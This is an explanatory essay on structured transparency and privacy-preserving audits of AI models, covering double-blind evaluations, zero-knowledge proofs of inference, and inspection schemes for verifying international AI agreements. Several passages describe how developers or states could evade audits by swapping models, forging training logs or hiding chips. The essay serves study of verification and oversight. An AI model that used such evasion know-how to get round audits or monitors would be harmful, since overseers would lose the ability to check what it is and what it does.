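The audit that Schnabl and colleagues built protects both sides' secrets and links the score to the model that customers use. Another system might provide only some of these protections. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) proposed a framework for working out which protections an exchange of information needs. The goal, which the paper calls structured transparency, is to let people put sensitive information to good use without exposing it to misuse. The paper's examples include medical research, household energy use and credit scoring.

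The December 2020 version of the paper, by Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke, Ben Garfinkel, Claudia Ghezzou Cuervas-Mons and Allan Dafoe, argues that the obstacles to sharing information safely are less fundamental than they often appear. The March 2024 revision, which has four more authors and a new abstract, is more cautious. It says the main obstacle cannot be removed, but that researchers in several fields have found ways to reduce the problems that make it worse.

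### Why sharing information is risky

The main obstacle is the copy problem. Once someone has a copy of some information, the sender can no longer control how that person uses it. If a hospital sends patients' scans to a researcher for one study, a contract may deter her from using them in another, but the hospital cannot stop her.

The bundling problem is that people often cannot share one fact without sharing others. A driver's licence proves that a customer is old enough to enter a bar, but it also shows the barman her address. She cannot show only her date of birth, because the barman needs the rest of the card to see that the date is hers.

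One solution is to let a trusted overseer see everything and report only what others need to know. The overseer then knows more than anyone else, so someone has to make sure they don't misuse that information. The 2020 version calls this the recursive oversight problem. Coe and Vaynman's neutral arms inspector raises the same problem.

The 2024 abstract adds the edit problem, which is that whoever holds the information can change it before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell. This problem had already appeared in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023), which gives the example of a company that receives an audited model and wants to know that nobody has modified it since the audit.

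### The five parts

Both versions divide structured transparency into the same five parts. Bluemke and colleagues compare them to the precautions someone might take when posting a letter:

| Part | What it guarantees | Example of a tool | Precaution with a letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process information without being able to read it | Secure multiparty computation (MPC) | An envelope |
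| Output privacy | The recipient cannot work backwards from the result to the inputs | Differential privacy | Leaving out personal details |
| Input verification | The inputs come from a source that the recipient trusts | Digital signatures | The writer's signature |
| Output verification | The result comes from the agreed calculation | Zero-knowledge proofs | A wax seal |
| Flow governance | Everyone with a stake in the information can be sure that its use stays within the agreement | MPC in which every party must take part | A safe with a combination lock |

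Some exchanges need only a few of the framework's components. An energy company might want to use household meter readings to reduce waste, but detailed readings can reveal when people are at home and even which television channel they watch. The company needs to protect the readings, but it may not need to verify them if nobody gains by falsifying them. If it also used the readings to set bills, households would have a reason to falsify them, and the company might need to verify them.

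### Auditing a secret credit-scoring model

Credit scoring, where both the lender's formula and the customers' records are secret, needs all five parts. The 2020 version uses it only as a short example, but a full audit could work as follows.

Suppose an outside auditor wants to know whether a bank's model refuses women more often than men. The bank has the model, and a credit bureau has records on 1,000 women and 1,000 men.

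**Input privacy.** The bank and the bureau split the model and the records into secret shares and run the model under MPC. The auditor learns only that the model refuses 300 of the women and 200 of the men. Without input privacy, the bank or the bureau would have to give its secrets to the other or to the auditor, and the recipient could keep a copy.

**Output privacy.** The auditor now repeats the test without one woman, Anna. The count of refused women falls by one, to 299, so the auditor learns that the model refuses Anna, even though MPC worked perfectly both times.

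Differential privacy solves this by adding a random number to each count. A common method draws the number z with a probability proportional to exp(−ε|z|), where a smaller ε means more noise. Whatever count the auditor then sees,

P(count | Anna refused) ≤ e^ε · P(count | Anna approved),

and the same holds with "refused" and "approved" exchanged. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so the count tells the auditor almost nothing about Anna. The noise changes each count by ten people on average, or one percentage point, which is too little to hide the ten-point gap between women and men.

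But the protection weakens with every question. After 50 questions about groups that include Anna, the factor could be as high as e⁵, or about 148, and the auditor might be nearly certain about her.

**Input verification.** The bank could submit a more lenient model than the one it uses, which refuses 200 people of each sex. To prevent this, the servers can check that the model's hash matches the one the bank published earlier and attaches to its lending decisions. The bureau could also falsify its records. If employers sign their workers' income figures, the servers can check the signatures under MPC without revealing the figures. A signature shows who vouched for a figure, but the employer may still have made a mistake.

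**Output verification.** Even with the right model and genuine records, the bank's server might alter the calculation to return 200 for both sexes. A zero-knowledge proof, or an MPC protocol secure against malicious parties, would expose this.

The proof must also cover the noise. A bank that chose its own "random" number could pick −95 and report 205 refused women instead of 300. An honest draw would lower the count by that much only about once in 27,000 tries, but the auditor does not know the true count, so would not notice. The parties therefore have to generate the noise together, as the State Department and the public would in the visa lottery that Kroll and colleagues describe.

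**Flow governance** concerns who decides which questions the auditor may ask and when she has to stop. If the bank controlled all the servers, it could use the bureau's records to target advertisements. If the bank, the bureau and the auditor each run a server and every calculation needs all three, none of them can start a new calculation alone. However, the bank can then block any question it dislikes.

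With MPC alone, the audit would therefore have exposed Anna and accepted the gentler model. Adding only noise would have protected Anna from the auditor, but someone would still have needed to hold both the model and the records to count the refusals.

### The first announcements and results

Trask leads OpenMined, a non-profit founded in 2017 that develops PySyft, a free software library for this kind of work. An early version relied largely on trust for one of the five parts. *Syft 0.5* (2021) describes an exchange in which a person with private data uses another party's model. The data owner cannot check the model personally and has to rely on the authority that issued the supplier's credentials.

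In 2022, Twitter announced that it would work with the non-profit OpenMined. Twitter's researchers had studied how far its algorithms amplified political content, but they could publish only aggregate data, so outsiders could not fully replicate the findings. According to Twitter's *Investing in privacy enhancing tech to advance transparency in ML*, the first milestone was to replicate the study on synthetic data, and the company hoped to share the real data later. OpenMined's *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency* described the non-profit's approach as a thesis that it was still testing. Outside access to Twitter's algorithms was still an aim when OpenMined's *From Privacy to Partnership* discussed a Royal Society report that featured the collaboration.

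A second project came from the Christchurch Call, a coalition against extremist content online that governments and technology companies formed after the 2019 terrorist mosque attacks in Christchurch, New Zealand. Its members wanted outsiders to study how platforms recommend content, but negotiations over access were difficult. According to the UK government's page *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, the platforms had legitimate concerns about privacy, security and trade secrets, and often kept the relevant information in physically protected facilities.

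In September 2022, the coalition's leaders announced the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, in which New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft would support OpenMined's tools. According to OpenMined, Microsoft pledged $500,000. Microsoft's *Expanding our commitments to countering violent extremism online* (2022) says the partners would start with a pilot as a "proof of function". *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, a report from November 2022, still describes the pilot as newly announced.

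In 2022, the United Nations set up a PET Lab where national statistical offices could try out privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs). The lab dealt with official statistics, not AI models.

The Christchurch initiative produced results in 2023. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a study of Dailymotion, a French video platform. Dailymotion loaded a secure server with data showing how strongly its algorithm recommended each video. It gave the researchers invented data of the same kind, which they used to write their program. Dailymotion then reviewed the program and ran it on the real data. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos, and neither side needed a lengthy legal review.

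In a second study, LinkedIn let researchers query roughly 70 million rows of data on what its algorithm had shown to users, using PySyft and OpenDP's differential privacy software. Beers and Toner also mention a similar collaboration with Twitter, but OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* names only LinkedIn and Dailymotion as the platforms that researchers audited.

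These studies showed that outsiders could get useful answers from data they never saw. The studies were weaker on verification. The Dailymotion researchers had to trust that the company had loaded complete and genuine data. Beers and Toner list as future work safeguards against companies that delete records or swap models.

### Applying the framework to AI governance

Bluemke and colleagues extended the framework from personal data to AI models in March 2023. They argue that regulators should first ask who needs to know what, when, and for which purpose, and then choose tools that allow only that flow of information, rather than focusing on privacy and access. They base this on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that people care less about keeping information secret than about whether it flows appropriately for its setting.

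With structured transparency, outside researchers could test a company's model without receiving a copy, and a public registry could record which models had passed. A school app's developer could check that the model version she was using was approved for conversations with children. The maker of a therapy app could confirm that its model followed guidelines without reading what patients said.

The paper also suggests letting employees report accidents anonymously while proving where they work. To show why sources need to be verified, it gives the example of Microsoft's chatbot, Bing Chat. Users posted many screenshots of the chatbot's strange behaviour on Twitter, and some were fake.

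Bluemke and colleagues acknowledge that private computation requires heavy computation or communication, and that the field lacked the general-purpose software needed for widespread use. They worry that companies will build incompatible auditing tools, so that an app developer could not check the result of an audit made with someone else's software. They recommend open standards like those of the internet, which would also prevent any one company from controlling the system.

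The paper gives little evidence that structured transparency worked for AI oversight. The only such project it describes is the Christchurch initiative, which it discusses in the future tense. It also claims that a company can solve the copy and bundling problems by letting people query a model over the internet instead of downloading it. This keeps the weights on the company's computers, but it lets the company see the auditor's questions.

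### Tests of hidden models from 2024 to 2026

After PySyft's use on social media, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, worked with OpenMined to let outsiders use it to investigate a language model's private training data. The project was meant mainly to demonstrate the method.

In 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic tried a test that let the institute keep its biology questions private and Anthropic keep its model private. They loaded both into a secure enclave on Nvidia H100 chips, and the enclave certified that it had run only the program both sides had approved. After setup, the test took less than two hours.

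Nothing in the trial was secret, because the model was GPT-2 and the questions came from a public dataset. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the participants' own account, calls the practical feasibility of such methods unproven. Beers and Toner are more optimistic, writing that researchers have solved the fundamental problems and that only engineering remains before the method can handle the largest models. They work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which OpenMined lists among PySyft's early supporters.

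Google DeepMind put a commercial model through such a test in August 2026. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare a model trained on the test questions to a student who has seen the exam in advance.

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller and cheaper models. AVERI, an institute that researches AI auditing, tested it with unpublished questions from MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers. OpenMined adds that the 2024 trial had not reached this milestone because it protected no real secrets.

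The enclaves ran in Google's own cloud, so the company under test owned the machines, and the evaluators depended heavily on the hardware. Google's announcement gives no scores. Neither Google's announcement nor OpenMined's describes a way for customers to check that the model they use is the one in the enclave. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues provides such a check.

### Objections

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect companies better than they protect evaluators. An evaluator's questions can reveal what she suspects. In the 2024 trial, Anthropic could not see the biology questions, but it could read the institute's program.

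The 2026 tests partly address this objection by hiding the questions, and in 2025 OpenMined was working on ways to hide the program too. Hiding the program would create a new risk for the company, because the program could copy the weights into its results. The enclave could limit the output to a few numbers, which cannot hold billions of weights, but an evaluator investigating an unexpected failure would want to see more.

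Trask and colleagues also raise the concern that people could use these tools for harm. A company could train a model on people's encrypted browsing histories, add differential privacy, and use the results to manipulate those people. This would preserve both input and output privacy. The framework ensures that information serves an agreed purpose, but the system's designers decide who has to agree.

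Flow governance could give privacy groups or the public's representatives a say in each new use. Trask and colleagues also expect legislators and regulators to set limits, since the tools can enforce a bad purpose as well as a good one. These checks matter more as people propose more ambitious uses. In *Security without dystopia*, Drexler (2024) proposes structured transparency for security systems that look for specific threats, such as bioterrorism, without mass surveillance. A government could use the same system to look for dissidents if it alone chose the targets.

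In every deployment that Beers and Toner had seen by early 2025, the owner could also reject any question. Dailymotion approved a study that turned out in its favour, but a company that expected an embarrassing result could have refused.

Beers and Toner reply that privacy, security and trade secrets are no longer conclusive reasons for companies to refuse access, so lawmakers can now concentrate on giving researchers legal rights. They point to a proposed American law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to provide internal information for research projects that the National Science Foundation approves. A regulator would need a similar power over AI laboratories to test their unreleased models.

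## How far the techniques were from the largest models at the end of 2022

A legal right to test a laboratory's model is of little use if the model is too large for the tools. By the end of 2022, researchers had applied cryptographic methods only to networks hundreds or thousands of times smaller than OpenAI's GPT-3. Secure enclaves add much less computation than cryptographic methods, but AI chipmakers had only just begun to include them.

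### The seven cases compared

The table sets the four technical proposals beside the tools or examples on which the three works on governance relied.

| Case | What it shows | What stays hidden | Which cheats it withstands | Largest model by December 2022 | Use outside research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Accountable Algorithms* | An agency followed a rule it had fixed in advance | The rule and the applications | An agency that changes the rule, but not one that invents applicants | None, only a design for a visa lottery | None known |
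| Multiparty computation (MPC) | The result of a joint calculation | Each party's input | Usually only semi-honest parties; malicious ones at a higher cost | A language model with 340 million weights | A sugar-beet auction, but no known AI inspection |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | An output came from committed weights | The weights | A malicious prover | ResNet-101, with 42.5 million weights | Private payments, but no known AI inspection |
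| Proof-of-learning | A training run took place | Nothing, from the verifier | Some forgers, but not those of 2022 | ResNet-50, with about 25 million weights | None known |
| Garfinkel's warhead example | An object matches a reference | The design of both | A host that presents a fake | No model, only blocks in a laboratory | None known |
| Secure enclaves, from the 2020 report | Which program gave an output | The weights and data | The machine's owner, unless the owner can break the chip | VGG16, with about 550 MB of weights | Fingerprint data on phones, but no known AI inspection |
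| Structured transparency | Depends on the tools | Whatever the parties agree to hide | Depends on the tools | None | Pilots announced, without results |

GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, about 500 times as many as the largest model in the table. That model ran under MPC, which usually assumes that nobody breaks the protocol. An inspector who expected cheating would have needed something closer to the zero-knowledge proofs. GPT-3 is about 4,000 times the size of the largest network proved that way.

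### Proving one token from GPT-3

The number of weights is a poor guide to how long a proof would take. Kang and colleagues' timings of three versions of MobileNet v2 on one machine are a better basis for an estimate. A neural network's work is mostly multiply-adds, in which the computer multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. TensorFlow's documentation lists 11 million, 97 million and 153 million multiply-adds per picture for the three versions. The proofs took 14.8, 15.8 and 16.1 seconds per million multiply-adds, so proving time grew roughly in proportion to their number.

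GPT-3 uses each of its weights about once for every token, which makes about 175 billion multiply-adds. Scaling up from the smallest MobileNet, which took 163 seconds, gives

175 billion / 11 million ≈ 15,900

15,900 × 163 s ≈ 2.6 million s ≈ 30 days.

At the slightly slower rate of the largest MobileNet, proving one token would take about 33 days. Proving an answer of a hundred tokens would take more than eight years on one machine, or about a month on a hundred such machines if each could prove one token.

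The main assumption is that proving time keeps growing in proportion to the work. The three measurements span a factor of 14, and GPT-3 needs more than a thousand times as many multiply-adds as the largest of them. The estimate also leaves out the softmax in GPT-3's attention layers, because Kang and colleagues' system could not prove softmax. It also assumes that GPT-3 would still work with the 8-bit weights and coarse fractions that made the MobileNet proofs fast. The MobileNets they proved scored 10 to 11 percentage points below the accuracy TensorFlow lists for the same sizes, although differences in training may explain part of that.

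The 30 days do not include hashing the weights. For the smallest MobileNet, hashing took about as long as proving the inference, but that network performs 11 million multiply-adds with only 1.66 million weights. GPT-3 uses each weight only once per token, so hashing would take longer relative to proving the inference. At the same time per weight, hashing GPT-3 would take about 200 days. One hash could be used for many tokens if a single proof covered them all, but a larger proof needs more memory.

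Even the proof for one token might have needed too much memory. Stored as the proof system's 254-bit integers, which take up 32 bytes each, GPT-3's weights alone would fill 5.6 TB. That is more than seven times the memory of the 755 GB machine on which *zkComposer* tested zkGPT in 2026. The prover would have to cut the calculation into pieces that fit, prove each piece, and prove that the output of one is the input to the next. This would add work but would also let many machines share the job.

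zkCNN might have been faster. It took 88 seconds to produce a proof for VGG16, which has 15 million weights. If that time grew in proportion to the number of weights, proving one token from GPT-3 would take about 12 days. Estimates for 2022 therefore range from days to months per token, for a model that normally produces several tokens a second.

Proving training was much further out of reach. Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, or about half as many multiply-adds, according to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). At the MobileNet rate, one machine would need about 74 billion years to prove those multiply-adds. Google's PaLM, from 2022, took about eight times as much computation to train as GPT-3.

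The gap for inference has since narrowed. GPT-3 was 4,000 times the size of ResNet-101, while the largest public models by 2026 were roughly 80 times or more the size of the largest model zkLLM had handled in 2024.

### Runs that nobody declares

Even if proofs had been instant and free, they would have covered only the calculations that a laboratory declared. A laboratory could have secretly trained a banned model on other machines, and all its proofs would still have been valid.

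*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is hard to fix. A state can give a credible account of what a particular team does but can hardly show that no other team exists. Inspectors therefore usually start from what a state declares and look separately for omissions. They can also use the fact that computing power is finite. The more of it a state can account for, the less is left for anything secret.

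A state with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips has 36.5 million chip-days of computation a year. If proofs or logs account for 99 per cent of that, 365,000 chip-days remain unaccounted for. By Shavit's figures, training GPT-3 would take 3,640 chip-days on H100s, so the state could secretly train it a hundred times. It could instead train three models that needed 10²⁵ operations each, but not one that needed 10²⁶. Such accounting is therefore most useful for ruling out the very largest runs.

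The calculation also assumes that the state has no more than 100,000 chips. If it has another 20,000 in an unmarked building, the inspector's sums will come out right and mean nothing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, accordingly divide the problem into four tasks:

| | Declared computing | Undeclared computing |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Confirm that models and outputs came about as claimed | Confirm that known data centres have no unexplained activity |
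| Is anything wrong or missing? | Confirm that the models, data and code have the required properties | Confirm that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips |

Zero-knowledge proofs and private tests belong in the left-hand column. For the right-hand column, an inspector needs to know who has the chips and where they are.

### Shavit's plan for inspecting chips

Shavit's plan combines a register of chips with physical inspections and training logs. He assumes what cryptographers call a covert adversary, which will cheat only if it can still appear to comply. The plan is designed so that a large secret training run would likely leave evidence on at least one inspected chip.

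A large model is too big for one chip, so each chip in a training run holds part of the weights. At random moments, the chip's built-in software pauses training, copies that part to the owner's storage and keeps a hash of it as a commitment. If the owner could predict these moments, they could swap in harmless-looking weights beforehand.

For each run in the data centre, the developer keeps a log, as in proof-of-learning, and gives the inspector hashes of it. When the inspector finds a hash on a chip, the developer must identify the run that produced it. The two sides then repeat parts of the run on a small cluster of computers that both trust, with no outside connection. The inspector learns whether the log is genuine and whether the run broke the rules, but does not see the data or the weights.

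In the supply chain, governments record each chip when it leaves the factory and every time it changes hands. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories worldwide that could make chips of the required quality, so he thought the total number of chips would be fairly easy to establish. An inspector can then pick chips at random from the register and ask to see them.

Shavit wants inspectors to examine chips physically because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can eventually defeat its remote attestation. Most such attacks visibly damage the chip. The inspector checks the serial number, reads the hashes and looks for signs of tampering. Owners who do not want inspectors in their data centres could send the chips to a neutral site.

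The number of inspections depends on how many chips carry evidence. To train GPT-3 within 30 days, a developer would need at least 121 H100s. If each chip saves a hash every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of them, or 115, will have saved at least one. If the developer owns 100,000 chips, the chance that s random inspections miss all 115 is

(1 − 115/100,000)^s.

This falls to 10 per cent when s is about 2,000, so the inspector must examine 2,000 chips a month, or about 24,000 a year. Larger runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. Shavit calculates that 771 inspections a year would be enough for a run of 10²⁵ operations, and 60 for a run thirteen times as large. The guarantee covers only runs at least twice the permitted size, because a hash from the permitted part of a run is not evidence of a violation.

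For a worldwide estimate, Shavit assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching any run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked a thousand chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021.

The log is the weakest part of Shavit's plan. Researchers had already shown how to forge proof-of-learning, and his version also has to withstand a developer that knows the true log and has ample resources to forge a false one. He suggests making developers commit to their data before a run begins, when they cannot know which weights the chip will record, and having inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. He leaves a provably secure method to future research.

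Inspectors have no simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until they do, Shavit would let owners exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only the remaining chips. The system would not stop anyone from copying a banned model once it existed.

Shavit considered MPC and zero-knowledge proofs for the training logs and called them "nonviable" for large runs because they were inefficient. But his plan depends on hashes at every stage. Commitments were the only cryptographic tool in this field that could already handle the largest models, because a computer can hash a file of weights quickly when it does not have to prove anything about them.

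### Technical and political obstacles

The amount of computation the proofs required was a purely technical obstacle. Researchers could reduce it without anyone's permission, and by 2024 they had done so for models of moderate size.

The lack of secure hardware was also a technical problem, but fixing it depends on chipmakers and takes longer. Harack and colleagues expect that chips with a new security feature would take several years to become a meaningful share of the world's stock. By 2023 companies had bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and Shavit warns that governments may be unable to upgrade, or even find, many of them.

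Some claims were too vague to prove. A ban on "dangerous" models, for example, could not be verified until governments agreed on what "dangerous" meant and researchers found a test that measured it. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could confirm that a model scored below an agreed limit, but someone would still have to show that the limit prevents the harm. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that the science of such tests is still in its early stages.

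Detecting undeclared computing is partly a technical problem and partly a political one. Finding a hidden data centre takes satellites, sales records and informants, which may fail. A state can make the search much easier by choosing to let inspectors in.

States' distrust of the tools is mainly political, though it has technical causes. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip after manufacture without destroying the chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining in detail one device in a thousand from the production line. This has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one compromised device if someone has tampered with a thousand, but less than a 10 per cent chance if they have tampered with a hundred. They add that an attacker may need to compromise only one device to steal a powerful model, and a sample of that size would almost certainly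 miss it.

Each side can check a zero-knowledge proof on its own computers, using software it wrote itself, without trusting the other side's chips as it might have to with an enclave. Speed comparisons leave out this advantage. But in 2022, a state that would accept only mathematical evidence had no practical way to get it for a large model.

### What later assessments considered ready

Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues, and Harack and colleagues all concluded that rival states could probably verify an agreement on AI, given enough political will and further research. The methods they studied rely mainly on hardware, inspections and people who know what a laboratory is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) sorted the hardware methods by how soon governments could use them.

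| Assessment | Ready or nearly ready | Needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors who count chips and install cameras; interviews and protection for whistleblowers | The great majority of methods, which need years of research |
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes; interviews | Security features in chips, devices that read network traffic, and sensors that measure activity such as power use |
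| Harack and colleagues | Checks on projects that states run jointly | Checks on what data centres compute, feasible after a few years of serious effort |
| *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Mostly monitoring and administrative enforcement | Proof of training, meters on chips and hardware off-switches |

The assessments therefore indicate that the technical methods were far from usable on the largest models in 2022, and that most still needed work several years later. They differ more on which methods to develop.

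Researchers disagree about how far verification can rely on people. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three of which depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They argue that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, although they say it is unclear how effective the three human layers would be. Harack and colleagues consider people too unreliable for an agreement to depend on their evidence alone, and would use it mainly as a cross-check.

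Proposals differ on where to put the hardware. Baker and colleagues think that features inside AI chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Harack and colleagues would use the confidential computing that some chips already have, but doubt that states could soon agree on anything new inside a chip. They prefer separate devices in the network, which can be made without the most advanced factories and might be ready after as little as several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one design, a secure processor in a tamper-proof case next to the AI chip, would take less than two years to develop and test. Baker and colleagues warn that the strongest versions of such devices would require new hardware around the chips.

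Harack and colleagues' preferred scheme still uses cryptographic commitments, but it relies on a jointly guarded building instead of a zero-knowledge proof. While a data centre is running, its chips or network devices produce commitments to all the code, weights and data they handle. The state later takes the real data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together. Computers there check the data against the commitments, run the agreed tests and release only the results.

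*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) takes the network approach by recording evidence of everything that enters and leaves a group of AI chips. This evidence could show whether declared work took place and whether known data centres did anything else. The paper does not cover hidden data centres.

Some simpler methods need no access to the laboratory's code. Scher and Thiergart favour restricting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. That link could still carry text to customers, which is a small amount of data, but it would be too slow for the gradients the group would have to exchange with other groups to train a large model together. Inspectors would only have to check the cables and keep monitoring them.

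Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for enforcing agreements on AI. Seven include on-site inspectors, and four include what they class as cryptographic proof of training. Their example is Shavit's scheme, which does not use zero-knowledge proofs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives proof of training more weight. It lists the method as one of four research priorities, because it would let states show compliance without revealing their secrets, and as one of the methods a treaty needs most.

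*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from November 2025, would require either that inspectors watch the chips on site continuously or that owners switch them off until remote monitoring is reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat switching off as the last resort. Switching the chips off leaves no doubt about what they are computing, but the owner loses the use of them.

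Switching off chips works only if inspectors have found them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other parts of an agreement do. They cite Epoch AI, a research organisation, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but its catalogue of large data centres covered only 15 per cent of the total. Hundreds of thousands of chips, possibly millions, had no known owner.

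Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but they might miss a site of that size. By Shavit's figures, 10,000 H100s at full speed could complete a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations in about five months. That is 400 times the computation used to train GPT-3.

Better algorithms make the search harder still, because they let a developer reach the same capability with fewer chips. Some proposals would therefore also restrict research on algorithms, much of which leaves no trace as large as a data centre. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible ways to check such restrictions, including reviews of training code, search warrants and whistleblowers. He warns that some are not ready to use and others may prove undesirable.
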